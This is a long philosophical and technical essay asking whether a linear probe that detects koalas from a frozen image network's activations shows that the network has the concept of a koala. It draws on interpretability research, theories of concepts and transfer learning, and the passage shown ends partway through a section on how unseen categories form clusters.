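# Does learning to classify koalas show that a neural network has the concept of a koala?

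## The koala question and the terms it needs

An image classifier is a neural network that takes a photograph as input and outputs the name of a category. Engineers often reuse such a network for categories that were not in its training. Suppose someone trains one on many photographs of dogs, cars, mushrooms and other things, but no koalas. An experimenter then gathers a few hundred new photographs, labels each one "koala" or "not koala", and runs them through the network. The experimenter trains a small classifier on the numbers that the network computes internally, leaving the network unchanged. On fresh photographs, the small classifier identifies koalas with few mistakes.

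Did the network already have the concept of a koala, or did it have only simpler features, such as round ears, grey fur and large noses, from which the new classifier built the category? Nobody seems to have published exactly this experiment on koalas, though each step is routine and people have run closely related experiments on other animals.

Koala, wombat and wallaby are among the thousand categories in ImageNet's *1000 synsets for Task 2 (same as in ILSVRC2012)*, the official category list for the photographs on which many image networks train. *Concept Generalization in Visual Representation Learning* (Sariyildiz, Kalantidis and colleagues, 2020) puts that training set at 1.28 million photographs, an average of nearly 1,300 per category, so a standard ImageNet network has already trained on many labeled koala photographs. A category counts as held out only when both its examples and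 its labels are gone from the training data. Deleting the koala label would not be enough if the pictures stayed in under another label. The giant panda, sloth bear and teddy bear, which are also ImageNet categories, can stay, and a network could learn a good deal about round ears and dark noses from them.

### Layers, activations and features

The network is a stack of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer below, computes many weighted sums of them, sets the negative sums to zero or applies a similar nonlinear function, and passes the results to the next layer. The first layer receives pixel values, and the last produces a score for each category in the training set. Each number in between comes from one unit, or neuron, and the full list a layer produces for one photograph is that layer's activation. Training adjusts the weights until the final scores are correct, without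 setting targets for the middle layers.

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied individual neurons for thousands of hours, many of them in an ImageNet network named InceptionV1, and concluded in *Zoom In* that there is still order in the middle of a network. They found detectors for edges and curves in the early layers, and units that respond to floppy ears or wheels in later layers. A feature is a property of the input that the activations track in this way. It amounts to one number per picture, such as how much floppy ear the picture contains.

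Only some features correspond to a single neuron. InceptionV1, for example, has a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and no word covers all three. Researchers therefore describe features as directions as well as neurons. If the activation is a point in a space with one axis per neuron, a direction is an arrow in that space, which represents a weighted combination of neurons. The distance of the point along the arrow gives the strength of the feature.

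Features also build on one another. Olah and colleagues traced a dog-head detector back to eyes, snout, fur and tongue, and a car detector back to windows at the top of its field and wheels at the bottom. Eyes and snouts are lower-level components of the dog head because they are simpler than a whole head and other animals have them too. For a koala, these components would include round ears and grey fur.

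Olah and colleagues report that researchers disagree about whether such features are what they seem to be. They also say that people lack clear language to distinguish "a texture detector highly correlated with an object" from "an object detector". The same difficulty arises when asking whether a network has the concept of a koala.

### A readout on a fixed network

Transfer learning takes what a network learned on a task with plenty of data and applies it to a task with little. One way is to retrain the whole network on the new pictures, which changes the weights in every layer. The other is to keep the weights fixed and train only a small classifier, called a readout, on the network's activations. *Benchmarking Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification* (2025), a study of pictures of dividing cells, recommends readouts where labelled examples are scarce, because a readout has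 few weights to fit.

Sariyildiz and colleagues used the same procedure on a large scale. They took 31 networks pretrained on the ImageNet categories, recorded the activations just below each network's final classifier, and fitted readouts for 5,000 further categories, in some runs from a single picture per category. They strictly avoided overlap between the new categories and the pretraining ones, removing "cat", for example, because the networks had been pretrained on "tiger cat".

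Only a readout trained on a fixed network can help answer the koala question. If the experimenter retrained the whole network, it might learn to represent koalas during the retraining, so success would not be evidence about the network as it was before. With the weights fixed, the activation for a given koala photograph is the same list of numbers whether or not anyone labels koalas.

The simplest readout for a yes-or-no category is linear:

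p = sigmoid(w·z + b)

Here z is the activation, the list of numbers that the chosen layer produces for one photograph. The list w has the same length and gives a weight for each number in z. The dot means to multiply each number by its weight and add up the results. The number b is added to this sum, and so sets how large the sum must be for the readout to answer "koala". The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−t)), converts any total t to a number between 0 and 1. A total of zero gives 0.5, and a large positive total gives a number close to 1. The result p is the readout's estimate of the probability that the photograph shows a koala. Training chooses w and b from the labelled photographs and does not change how the network computes z. Since w has one entry per neuron, it is a direction in activation space.

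In an invented example, a layer has only three neurons, which track round ears, grey fur and a large dark nose. A koala photograph gives z = (0.9, 0.8, 0.7), and training has produced w = (3, 2, 4) and b = −5. The weighted sum is 2.7 + 1.6 + 2.8 = 7.1. Adding b gives 2.1, so p is about 0.89. A grey cat with z = (0.1, 0.9, 0.1) gets a total of −2.5 and a p of about 0.08. Real layers are much longer. ResNet-50, a common image network, ends in 2,048 channels, so a koala readout on their averages would have 2,049 numbers to learn, compared with about 25 million in the network.

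A probe is a readout trained to find out what a network's activations contain. It uses the same mathematics as the cell classifier, which is trained to perform a task. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the term for classifiers of the form softmax(Wh + b), which handle many categories and reduce to the sigmoid formula when there are only two. They compared probes to thermometers because probes can take readings at many places in the network without altering it. They also pointed out that one can fit a probe to labels that played no part in the network's training, as the koala experiment does. If a linear probe sorts new photographs well, the category is decodable from that layer by a linear readout. The word "linear" matters because a more elaborate readout might recover things that a linear one misses.

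### The argument and its rival

The case for saying that the network has the concept goes like this.

Premise 1. Nobody taught the network koalas.

Premise 2. A small readout on its activations classifies koalas in new photographs.

Premise 3. So small a readout could succeed only if the network already had the concept.

Conclusion. The network has the concept of a koala.

The conclusion follows from premises 2 and 3 alone. Premise 1 makes it interesting, because the concept would then have arisen without anyone supplying it. An experimenter can make premise 1 true by cleaning the training data and can check premise 2 by running the test, so the dispute is about premise 3.

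There is a good deal to say for it. Something has to do the work of getting from pixels to "koala", and a weighted sum cannot do much of it. Alain and Bengio fitted probes for the thousand ImageNet categories at sixteen successive points in ResNet-50. The error on new pictures was 94 percent at the first of these points and fell to 31 percent at the last. Every probe was the same simple kind of classifier, so the improvement must come from the layers. (Part of it may be a matter of length, as the first probe had 256 numbers to work with and the last had 2,048.)

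The layers rearrange the information in a photograph until a weighted sum can use it. They don't add any, since no layer can contain more information about the photograph than the pixels did, as Alain and Bengio point out. On this view, if a readout can identify koalas with two thousand weights, the layers before it have already separated koalas from everything else, and a network that does this looks very much like one that has the concept.

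On the rival reading, all of this is right except the last step. The layers did rearrange the information, but not necessarily around koalas. The network supplied features for round ears, grey fur and dark noses, each useful for telling other animals apart, and the readout learned how to combine them from the few hundred labels. In the invented example above, none of the three numbers in z stands for "koala". Only the list of weights (3, 2, 4) is specific to koalas, and it came from the labels. The readout adds very little, but what it adds could be exactly what is in dispute. A network that did have a koala feature would also support an accurate readout, with nearly all its weight along that single direction, and accuracy on new photographs may be identical in the two cases.

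InceptionV1 illustrates what a ready-made feature can look like. Olah and colleagues found that it has separate pathways for dog heads facing left and dog heads facing right, which join in units that respond to both. This somewhat surprised them, because the network could have relied on a jumble of eyes, fur and snout instead. But about a hundred of its training categories were kinds of dog, which created a strong pressure towards good dog detectors. Training without koalas creates no such pressure towards a koala detector. A network trained that way could still have a koala feature, but components are the more natural first guess.

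A study of snakes is close to the koala case, and its results give some support to both answers. In *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data*, Konz, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) trained small image networks on a tenth of ImageNet, then fitted linear probes to tell snakes from a random assortment of other things. If the probe separates the two groups, they write, "we take this as evidence that the model has learned the concept", which is the inference in premise 3. They then ranked the network's training pictures by their effect on the probe's answers. For probes on deeper layers, the pictures that mattered most showed whole snakes, which fits the view that the network had something like the concept. For an early layer, they showed snake-like textures. When the probe could use only a handful of neurons in a later layer, nearly all the pictures at the extremes of the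 ranking had a honeycomb texture that resembles scales, as one would expect if the probe were working from components. The networks had learned seventeen kinds of snake by label, so premise 1 did not hold for them.

### What hangs on the answer

Interpretability is the study of what networks learn and why they behave as they do, and a fair amount of it depends on inferences of this kind. In probing, researchers train a classifier on a model's activations, and if it succeeds, they conclude that the model represents what the classifier was trained to detect. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) calls linear probing one of the simplest and most widely used ways of finding concepts inside language models. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), probing flourished between 2016 and 2019, when researchers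 tested whether they could extract properties such as sentence length and syntactic categories from a layer's activations.

Researchers have also looked for concepts in networks that play games. AI Impacts' *Do neural networks learn human concepts?* treats its title as an open question and cites a 2021 study by McGrath and colleagues, which used probes to show when and where human chess concepts appear in the chess network AlphaZero. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies linear probes to a network that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. It defines the concepts it tests for as mappings from inputs to fixed classes, such as the number of empty targets on the board. Under a definition like that, there is little difference between classifying koalas and having the concept of one, but whether it is the right definition for koalas is a separate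 question.

Barez and colleagues urge caution about what one concludes from finding information in a network, and *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* adds that a model may not use a decodable feature in its predictions. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of models that control robots, observes that the word "represents" covers claims of very different strength. The weakest is that someone can extract a correlated signal, and the strongest is that editing the signal changes what the model does. The koala readout by itself establishes only the weakest claim.

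Premise 3 specifies a "small" probe because a probe with enough capacity may learn the task by itself, as *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes, and its success would then reveal little about the network. But Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, argue that even a linear probe is too permissive a test. If a network with random weights has enough units, a linear probe can accurately read almost any sufficiently smooth property of the input from it. In their simulation, a linear probe recovered two hidden coordinates from an untrained network about a hundred units wide as well as it did from a trained network.

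If the same held for koalas, premise 3 would be false as stated, because nobody would say a network with random weights has the concept of a koala. But two coordinates in a simulation are very different from animals in photographs, and when Kutluozen and colleagues examined six pretrained vision networks, they found structure beyond what random weights provide.

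## Telling koalas apart and having the concept of a koala

According to premise 3, a small readout could find koalas only if the network already had the concept. Whether that is true depends on what it takes to have a concept, and philosophers disagree about this even for people. Four claims about a network and koalas are easy to confuse, though each is stronger than the one before.

Discrimination is the weakest. A system discriminates koalas if it sorts them from other things better than chance on new examples, by whatever means. In the koala experiment, the network and the readout do this together, since the network alone has no way to answer "koala".

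A category is decodable from a layer if a readout of a specified kind can recover it from the layer's activations. Decodability is more informative than discrimination because it identifies a specific layer and limits how much processing the readout can do. The limit matters because a large classifier trained on raw pixels could also discriminate koalas, and nobody would conclude that the pixels had the concept.

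The claim that a network uses the information is stronger, because it means that the network's later computation depends on that information. A layer might carry the difference between koalas and wombats even though no later layer uses it. A network with koalas held out would be using the koala information in an earlier layer if something in its ordinary output, perhaps a low score for "teddy bear", depended on that information.

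Integration is the most demanding. The koala representation must connect with others so as to support inferences, from koala to marsupial and from marsupial to pouch, even when no pouch is visible. (The order of the four is not quite strict, because later layers might use information in a form that a linear readout misses.)

A successful readout establishes discrimination and decodability. If having the concept of a koala meant only this, premise 3 would be true by definition and the conclusion would only repeat premise 2. The conclusion is interesting only if having the concept also requires use, integration or both. Premise 3 then means that any network from which koalas can be decoded also uses koala information or connects it with other things. The readout's accuracy cannot confirm this claim about how networks work inside.

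### The bear-believer and the blind zoologist

Two invented people help to show that someone can have either the ability to pick out koalas by sight or the concept of a koala without the other. The first picks koalas out of any set of photographs without a mistake, but she thinks they are a kind of bear and knows nothing else about them. The second is a zoologist, blind from birth, who has studied koalas for decades and knows their anatomy, diet and breeding. He cannot tell whether a photograph shows a koala.

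Nearly everyone would grant that the zoologist has the concept, so picking koalas out in photographs is not necessary for having it. He can still identify a koala by touch, but being able to tell koalas apart by any means of one's own also looks unnecessary. Someone who has read a single encyclopedia entry on koalas, and would leave any doubtful case to a zookeeper, can still wonder whether koalas sleep a lot or hope to see one. In *Radical Concept Nativism*, a paper on how people acquire concepts, Laurence and Margolis (2002) count deference to experts among the ways a person's concept can stay connected to the things it is about.

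It is harder to say whether being able to tell koalas apart from other things is sufficient for having the concept. The person who thinks koalas are bears seems to have a false belief about koalas, which she could hardly have without being able to think about them. But she might have only the concept of a certain look. A lifelike toy koala would help to decide. Suppose she calls it one of those bears, then learns that it is full of foam. If she withdraws the label, she was trying to classify a kind of animal by its appearance. If she sees no reason to withdraw it, she had only the appearance in mind. The koala readout gives the toy's photograph a high p and can't correct this, because it has no input for the information that the toy is full of foam.

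She also has more information to reason from than the readout does. Her mistaken belief that koalas are bears integrates koalas with other things she knows, so she can correctly infer that koalas breathe, eat and have warm blood.

There is a more general reason not to equate a concept with a sorting habit. If a concept applied to whatever a person applied it to, nobody could ever misapply one. Laurence and Margolis think any theory with this consequence should be rejected without further argument.

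### Recognition and combination

Some philosophers have nevertheless held that being able to recognize instances is part of having certain concepts. Recanati (2002), in *The Fodorian Fallacy*, gives the example of WATER (philosophers write the names of concepts in capitals), which on this view rests on a capacity to recognize water in normal conditions. If KOALA were a recognitional concept based on sight, the person who believes koalas are bears would meet the main condition for having it, and the blind zoologist would have to be thinking of koalas using a different concept.

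The philosopher of mind Jerry Fodor denied that there are any recognitional concepts. People can think indefinitely many thoughts because they can combine concepts, such as RED and APPLE to get RED APPLE. Fodor inferred that whatever is essential to a concept must combine in the same way, but the ability to recognize things does not. A person can have the concept WATER TANK without being able to recognize water tanks, and someone who can recognize them does not do it by recognizing water. Likewise, a person who can recognize every koala might not recognize a koala hospital. Fodor concluded that recognition is not essential to WATER or to any other concept.

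Recanati accepts that recognition fails to combine but rejects Fodor's conclusion. If having the concept KOALA requires being able to recognize koalas, then having KOALA HOSPITAL requires it too, because nobody can have the whole concept without its parts. That is enough to explain how concepts combine. Fodor's argument also requires a separate ability to recognize koala hospitals that derives from the ability to recognize koalas, but concepts can combine without one.

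The reply seems right, but it shows only that Fodor's argument does not rule out recognitional concepts. *The notion of a recognitional concept and other confusions* (2010) finds fallacies in Fodor's attacks but still recommends giving up the notion. The case of the blind zoologist is a better reason to doubt that the concept of a koala is recognitional than any argument about how concepts combine.

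Both sides agree that concepts combine. The philosopher Gareth Evans made a version of this a condition on thought, which he called the generality constraint. Anyone who can think that a is F and that b is G must also be able to think that a is G and that b is F. So a person who can think that this animal is a koala and that the panda is asleep must also be able to think that this animal is asleep and, falsely, that the panda is a koala. The bear-believer meets this condition, but the koala readout does not, because it produces a single number and has nothing to combine it with. An experimenter could train a second readout for "asleep" and multiply the two results, but then the experimenter would be doing the combining. Evans's condition may well be too demanding for any image classifier. Of the four claims, integration is the closest to this condition.

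### Prototypes and theories

Another tradition is concerned with what concepts are made of. On the prototype account, as Laurence and Margolis describe it, a concept has a statistical structure, meaning that its parts stand for properties that members of the category tend to have. No single property is required, so a koala that has lost an ear still counts as a koala.

The prototype account is the most favourable to a koala classifier, because a linear readout is a weighted sum of features, which is very nearly a prototype. If prototypes are concepts, something in the experiment has the concept of a koala. But the readout's weights were learned from the labels, so the prototype account supports the rival reading unless the network already contained a feature that combined the parts in roughly the same way.

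Fodor also rejected prototypes, again because they do not combine. The typical pet is a dog or a cat and the typical fish is something like a trout, but the typical pet fish is a goldfish. One of his own examples, GRANDMOTHERS MOST OF WHOSE GRANDCHILDREN ARE MARRIED TO DENTISTS, has no typical member.

According to theory accounts, having a concept depends on beliefs about what makes something a member of the category, and appearance is only evidence of membership. Laurence and Margolis report a 1991 experiment by Gelman and Wellman that gives this some support. The experimenters asked four- and five-year-olds to imagine a dog without its blood and bones, with only the fur left, and then a dog without its fur. Each time, they asked whether it was still a dog and whether it could still do what dogs do. The children were more likely to say that losing the insides made a difference. For containers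 such as jars, they treated neither change as especially important. Their average score ranged from 65 to 93 percent correct, depending on the type of question. Answers to questions about drawings are indirect evidence of what a concept contains, but they suggest that even small children do not take "dog" to mean anything with a certain appearance.

If that is right, the zoologist has the full concept, and someone who thinks koalas are bears has a partial version that includes an error. The koala experiment doesn't test whether the network has the kind of beliefs that theory accounts require.

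### Information, use and error

Philosophers who write about neural networks often begin by asking when an internal state represents a thing at all, which is a more modest question than whether the network has a concept of it. One old answer is that a state represents a thing by carrying information about it, as smoke carries information about fire. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) notes that such theories explain why probes matter to the question, since probes are used to find information in activations.

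These theories have trouble explaining how representations can be wrong. In the philosopher Fred Dretske's sense of "information", a state carries the information that there is a koala only if there is one, so a state cannot carry false information. Fodor called a closely related difficulty the disjunction problem, and *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that any theory of representation must deal with it. Suppose a unit in a network responds to koalas and also, in poor light, to teddy bears. We could say that it represents koalas and is sometimes wrong, or that it represents koalas-or-teddy-bears-in-poor-light and is never wrong. If a state represents whatever causes it, only the second description is available.

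In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Jacqueline Harding, a philosopher at Stanford, turned these concerns into three criteria that researchers can test. Under her framework, which she developed for language models, a pattern of activations represents a property if it bears information about the property, the system uses that information to perform its task, and the activation could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property for some input. She regards the criteria as building blocks for a theory of representation and does not claim that they are strictly necessary and sufficient.

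A successful probe settles the first criterion. If Z is the label and h the activation, the information that they share is

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

where H(Z) measures the uncertainty about the label beforehand and H(Z | h) the uncertainty that remains once the activation is known. A probe's expected loss on new examples (its cross-entropy, a penalty for giving the correct label a low probability) cannot be smaller than H(Z | h), so subtracting it from H(Z) gives a minimum for the shared information. In an invented case where half the pictures show koalas, H(Z) is 1 bit. A probe with a loss of 0.2 bits would show that the layer carries at least 0.8 bits about whether the picture shows a koala. The pixels carry at least as much, however, so the information criterion alone cannot tell a network that has the concept from the image file.

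The second criterion excludes the image file. Harding's test is to reduce the activation's information about the property, leave everything else unchanged, and see whether the system's output gets worse. Nobody knows exactly how the later layers read the information, so she requires the change to reduce how much of it every plausible probe can extract.

For the third criterion, she imagines a language model that wrongly judges the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical because it has treated "waltzes" as a verb. The activation is in error because it leads the rest of the system to process a noun as a verb. The equivalent for koalas would be an activation that leads the rest of the network to process a wombat as a koala.

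Whether the koala experiment meets the criteria depends on what counts as the system. Harding divides a system into an upstream part, which produces the activation, and a downstream part, which turns it into an output. If the downstream part is the readout and the task is sorting koalas, the system easily meets all three criteria: the activation carries the information, the readout uses it, and a high p for a wombat is an error. But nobody disputes that the network and the readout together can sort koalas. If the downstream part is instead the network's own upper layers, and the task is the one the network was trained on, there is no koala label, and it is unclear what it would mean for those layers to process a picture as a koala, rightly or wrongly. Premise 3 is about the network without the readout, but the experiment tests the two together.

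Teleosemantic theories offer another answer to the disjunction problem, but it weakens premise 3 further. On these theories, a state represents what it has the function of representing, and it gets that function from a history of selection or successful use. If a state's function is to respond to koalas, its response to a teddy bear is an error. *The Concept of Representation in ML* argues that such functions need not come only from biological evolution, so a network's training might supply them. But if koalas were held out of training, then on a strict version of this view no state of the network could have the function of representing them, however well a readout performs. Premise 1, which made the conclusion interesting, would then be a reason to doubt the conclusion.

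*Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) offers four conditions that are together sufficient for representation, and the possibility of error is not a separate one. It leaves open whether the four are also necessary. An internal state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. Yetman's example is a map of Toronto, which carries information about the streets and also about the ink that was available at the printer's factory. The map represents only the streets, because its owner's behaviour depends on them. Koala information in a held-out network could be like the information about the ink, which a specialist can recover but the map's owner never uses.

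Yetman also declines to say whether the representations that meet his conditions are concepts. Showing that a network has such representations of koalas would therefore not settle whether it has the concept of a koala.

### Having a concept and being able to acquire one

Someone who has never come across koalas does not have the concept of a koala, but may have it after a minute of looking at them in a zoo. Being able to acquire a concept easily is different from already having it. In the koala experiment, the readout is trained on a few hundred labelled photographs before it passes the test. The obvious explanation is that the photographs supplied what the network was missing.

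Fodor's argument against explanations of this kind is the best philosophical support for premise 3. Laurence and Margolis explain it with an experiment in which a person has to learn the meaning of an invented word, "flurg". She sorts cards into flurg and not flurg, and the experimenter tells her each time whether she was right. Suppose that "flurg" means green. She may first guess that it means circular, drop that guess when the answers contradict it, and eventually settle on green. But to test the guess that flurg things are green, she must already be able to think of things as green, so she has learned a word for a concept that she had all along.

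Training a koala readout works in much the same way, with the labels as the experimenter's answers. The possible guesses are all the possible settings of w and b, and training can only select one of them. If one setting picks out koalas, the network's activations could express that category before anyone supplied a label, and the labels only showed which of the many expressible categories people call "koala". On this view, premise 3 is true because learning never adds to what a system can express.

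Fodor allowed an exception, though. A person can learn that "flurg" means green or square from evidence about green things and square things, without having had the concept GREEN OR SQUARE before. Concepts with parts can be new. He therefore needed a second step, to show that the concepts behind ordinary words have no parts. In the version that Laurence and Margolis consider the most robust, the whole argument is this:

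1. Every concept is either constructed from primitive concepts or innate.
2. Concepts constructed from primitives have internal structure.
3. The concepts that correspond to single words have no such structure.
4. So these concepts are innate.

Fodor's main evidence for the third step was that definitions keep failing. For example, "to paint" can't just mean "to cover with paint", because a paint factory that explodes and covers bystanders with paint hasn't painted them. Requiring that a person do the covering isn't enough, because someone who kicks over a bucket and covers their own shoes with paint hasn't painted their shoes. Requiring that the person do it intentionally also fails, because Michelangelo intentionally covered the Sistine ceiling with paint, but he was painting a picture on the ceiling, not painting the ceiling. Fodor accepted the consequence that the concept CARBURETOR is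 innate, along with tens of thousands of others.

The second step does not help the defender of premise 3. A linear readout is built from parts, such as the ears, fur and nose in the three-neuron example. If such a combination is the concept, Fodor's exception applies, and the network may have had only the parts. If the concept has no parts, the success of a weighted sum is not evidence that the network had it. The defender could still be right if the network had a koala feature all along, but that needs separate evidence.

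Being able to express a category is also too weak a test for having a concept. Nearly every setting of a readout's weights picks out some category of pictures, though most of these categories interest no one. By this test, every network would have an immense number of concepts, even one with random weights. It is more natural to say that a network has the parts of a concept beforehand and forms the whole when its readout is trained, just as a reader who first meets Fodor's phrase about grandmothers and dentists has had the parts of that concept for years but forms the whole when she reads the phrase.

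Most philosophers have found Fodor's conclusion incredible. Hilary Putnam objected that evolution could not have given people the concept of a carburetor before carburetors existed, but Laurence and Margolis point out that this does not show which step of the argument is wrong. They think the argument fails because Fodor, like many of his critics, assumes that people can learn a concept only by building it from others. In their view, people can also learn new primitive concepts.

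They argue this from Fodor's own later theory of what gives a concept its content. On that theory, a person's representation means DOG because dogs cause it, and other things cause it only because dogs do. A large cat on a dark night may trigger the representation, but it would not if dogs didn't, while dogs would trigger it even if cats never did. The theory doesn't require the person to believe anything in particular about dogs. By this standard, the person who believes koalas are bears has the concept of a koala despite her mistake, provided that her representation depends on koalas in the right way.

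Laurence and Margolis give an account of how a representation could come to depend on a kind of animal in this way. In their account, a child who meets an unfamiliar animal forms a new mental representation and begins to store information with it, first about the animal's shape and then about its markings, movements and sounds. In experiments by Barbara Landau and her colleagues, three-year-olds extended a new noun to objects of the same shape 95 percent of the time, and to objects of a different shape 60 percent of the time. The child also tends to assume that members of a kind share some underlying nature, and so will stop using the word for something that turns out to be a convincing fake. Together, the stored information and this tendency keep the representation tied to the animal. The representation is not made out of the stored information, which can change while the meaning stays the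 same. Laurence and Margolis call this a bare sketch, and they concede that nobody knows which theory of content is correct.

Susan Carey, a developmental psychologist, also holds that learners can gain concepts they could not express before. Her best-known example is counting. Children first learn the number words as a sequence with almost no meaning, and use that sequence as a framework while they work out what the words stand for.

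In the koala experiment, the readout's output is the closest thing to the child's new representation. The weights store the information about typical appearance, and the labelled photographs take the place of the child's encounters. Nothing corresponds to the child's tendency to reject fakes. If Laurence and Margolis are right about how children acquire such representations, we would expect an accurate readout from a system that acquired a koala representation during the experiment, using features well suited to forming one.

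### What philosophers say of neural networks

In *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks* (2023), the philosopher of science Tim Räz deliberately sets a low standard for having a concept. He ties concepts to abilities and does not require consciousness or mental states. He distinguishes a concept's extension, the things that fall under it, from its meaning. A network shows that it has the extension through its patterns of activation. To have the meaning, it must also represent some inferential relations, for example that a cat is an animal and usually has fur and four legs. Decodability would partly show that a network has the extension of "koala". Having the meaning is a form of integration, and the readout has at most half of it, because its weights lead from grey fur to koala but not from koala back to fur.

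Räz thinks there is evidence that networks acquire concepts that nobody labelled. His main example comes from Bau and colleagues, who trained a network to recognize scenes and found that one unit had come to detect airplanes, apparently because airplanes help to identify hangars and airfields. This is a case of a concept learned without a label, but it differs from the koala experiment because the training pictures of hangars included many airplanes, whereas a network with koalas held out is trained on no pictures of koalas.

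Räz also doubts that current methods can identify which concept a network has. They all rely on sets of examples at some point, and the same examples fit many concepts. He suggests that where people see a plane, the network may be responding to "a shiny tube with horizontal bars". A few hundred photographs of koalas in eucalyptus trees would fit both "koala" and "grey animal in the fork of a tree". He recommends combining methods with different weaknesses, which can raise confidence without giving certainty.

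Philosophers disagree about whether abilities are the right test for having a concept. McGinn argues in *Fodor on Concept Possession* that concepts may be the basis of abilities but are not themselves abilities, much as eyes are not acts of seeing. He adds that abilities come in degrees, while having a concept does not. If he is right, a readout that is 97 percent accurate does not show that a network has 97 percent of a concept, and no score would settle whether the structure behind it was a koala concept or something else.

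Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, ask for more than Räz and are also more optimistic, though about language models, a different kind of network. They distinguish three tiers of understanding. In the first, conceptual understanding, a model has a feature that unites the many ways a thing can appear. In the second, understanding of the state of the world, the model links features into facts. In the third, principled understanding, it has found a compact rule that accounts for many facts at once. For koalas, the first tier would require a feature that responds to the word, to descriptions and to pictures, and that connects with features for "marsupial" and "furry". Understanding that koalas live in Australia would belong to the second tier.

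Beckmann and Queloz's main example of the first tier is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge that Templeton and colleagues found in Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic. The feature responds to mentions of the bridge in several languages and to images of it, and reaches its strongest values only for that bridge. Beckmann and Queloz do not think this is enough, since a mere correlate could behave the same way. They are persuaded by an intervention in which the researchers fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its own physical form. The model replied that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. The feature therefore has a causal role, and the absurd reply shows what a misapplication would look like. Beckmann and Queloz describe the result as a functional analogue of conceptual understanding.

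Beckmann and Queloz disagree with Fodor about connections between concepts. They draw on a tradition in which nobody grasps BACHELOR without grasping its links to MAN and UNMARRIED. If the link from koala to marsupial is of that sort, someone who believes koalas are bears does not fully grasp the concept of a koala, whereas on Fodor's theory she can have the concept fully. Beckmann and Queloz acknowledge that philosophers dispute whether a sharp line separates the connections that define a concept from those that are merely facts about the world.

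A koala feature in a language model might well pass all their tests, since the model's training data includes a lot about koalas, such as that they are marsupials. That makes the feature poor evidence about premise 3, which concerns a network trained without any examples of the category.

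## How a pretrained network learns a new category

The koala experiment depends on how the readout learns from the new photographs and on what was in the pretraining data, both of which the experimenter controls. Several teams have built working koala classifiers from pretrained networks, but each differs from the imagined experiment in at least one of these ways.

### Fitting the readout

The experimenter first removes the network's last layer, which produces the category scores, because a network trained without koalas has no score for them. The experimenter then crops each new photograph to the size the network accepts, runs it through the remaining layers once, and saves the activation with the photograph's label. With ResNet-50, 600 photographs give a table with 600 rows and 2,048 columns. The remaining work needs only this table and takes seconds on an ordinary laptop.

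A common way to fit the readout starts with the weights w and the number b at zero and goes through the photographs one at a time. Let y be 1 for a koala and 0 for anything else, and let p be the readout's current estimate. Each photograph then changes the weights by the rule

w ← w + η(y − p)z

where z is the photograph's activation and η is a step size that the experimenter chooses. (The same rule without the z updates b.) When p is close to y, almost nothing happens. When the readout misses a koala, it adds a share of that koala's activation to w, and when it takes a cat for a koala, it subtracts a share of the cat's.

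The invented layer has three neurons, for round ears, grey fur and a large dark nose, and the step size here is 1. At the start, p is 0.5 for every photograph. A koala with z = (0.9, 0.8, 0.7) moves w to (0.45, 0.40, 0.35) and b to 0.5. The grey cat, with z = (0.1, 0.9, 0.1), now gets a p of about 0.72, which is far too high, and the correction moves w to roughly (0.38, −0.25, 0.28). The weight for grey fur is now negative because the cat has grey fur too, while the weights for the ears and nose have kept most of their value. The values would take many more photographs to settle.

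However long training continues, w remains a sum of the training photographs' activations, each multiplied by a positive or negative number. The activations come from the network, but the numbers depend on the labels.

The last step is to test the readout on photographs that were not used to fit it. These should also be taken in a different place, because if all the koala photographs show the same few animals at one zoo, the readout could do well by detecting the enclosure.

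### Fine-tuning changes what the experimenter wants to measure

Retraining the whole network on the new photographs, called fine-tuning, starts in much the same way, but the corrections pass back from the readout through all the layers. Every weight in the network moves slightly in the direction that would have improved the answer. Accuracy after fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence of what the original network represented. An experimenter could start with random weights and train on enough koala photographs to get a good classifier, but nobody would conclude that the random weights had represented koalas.

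The two methods can also produce classifiers that rely on different cues. *Measuring spurious correlations with feature strength*, a LessWrong post about text classifiers, examines cases where two features coincide in the training data, so that either would fit the labels. It assigns each feature a strength that predicts which one a classifier will rely on when the two indicate different labels. The strengths for probes were only weakly correlated with those for fine-tuned classifiers. An explicit instruction to distinguish code from prose made the fine-tuned model rely more on that difference, but had no such effect on the probe. If every koala in the training photographs sat in a eucalyptus tree, a probe and a fine-tuned network might likewise classify a koala on a lawn differently, although this extrapolates from text to images.

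Some methods fall between a fixed network and full fine-tuning. *A neuroscience-inspired approach to transfer learning*, a summary of work by Luo and colleagues (2020), describes a network that keeps all its pretrained weights but gains 512 adjustable multipliers in a middle layer, each of which turns one group of features up or down. For targets such as Chihuahuas, adjusting these multipliers generally worked better than retraining the final layer's 4,096,000 weights. This suggests that re-weighting features a network already has can achieve a lot. But Chihuahuas were already a category in pretraining, and the multipliers change the activations in every later layer, so a readout placed in those layers would no longer measure the original network's activations. *Towards Understanding Feature Learning in Parameter Transfer* (2025) analyses another intermediate method, in which a new network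 copies half of its first-layer weights from a trained one and starts the other half at random.

Comparing fine-tuning with training from scratch can still provide indirect evidence about the original network. Tahir, Ganguli and Rotskoff (2025), in *Features are fate*, prove for simple networks that transfer does better than training from scratch when the pretrained features represent the new task well. If a pretrained network needed ten koala photographs and a randomly initialized one needed ten thousand, the pretrained network must have started with useful features. The comparison would not show whether these included a feature for koalas or only features for ears, fur and noses.

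### When unseen categories form clusters

A readout needs few labels if koala activations already lie close together and far from those of other categories. This can happen even in a network that has never processed a koala. The usual explanation is that related categories share parts, so features that help separate bears from dogs also respond to koalas.

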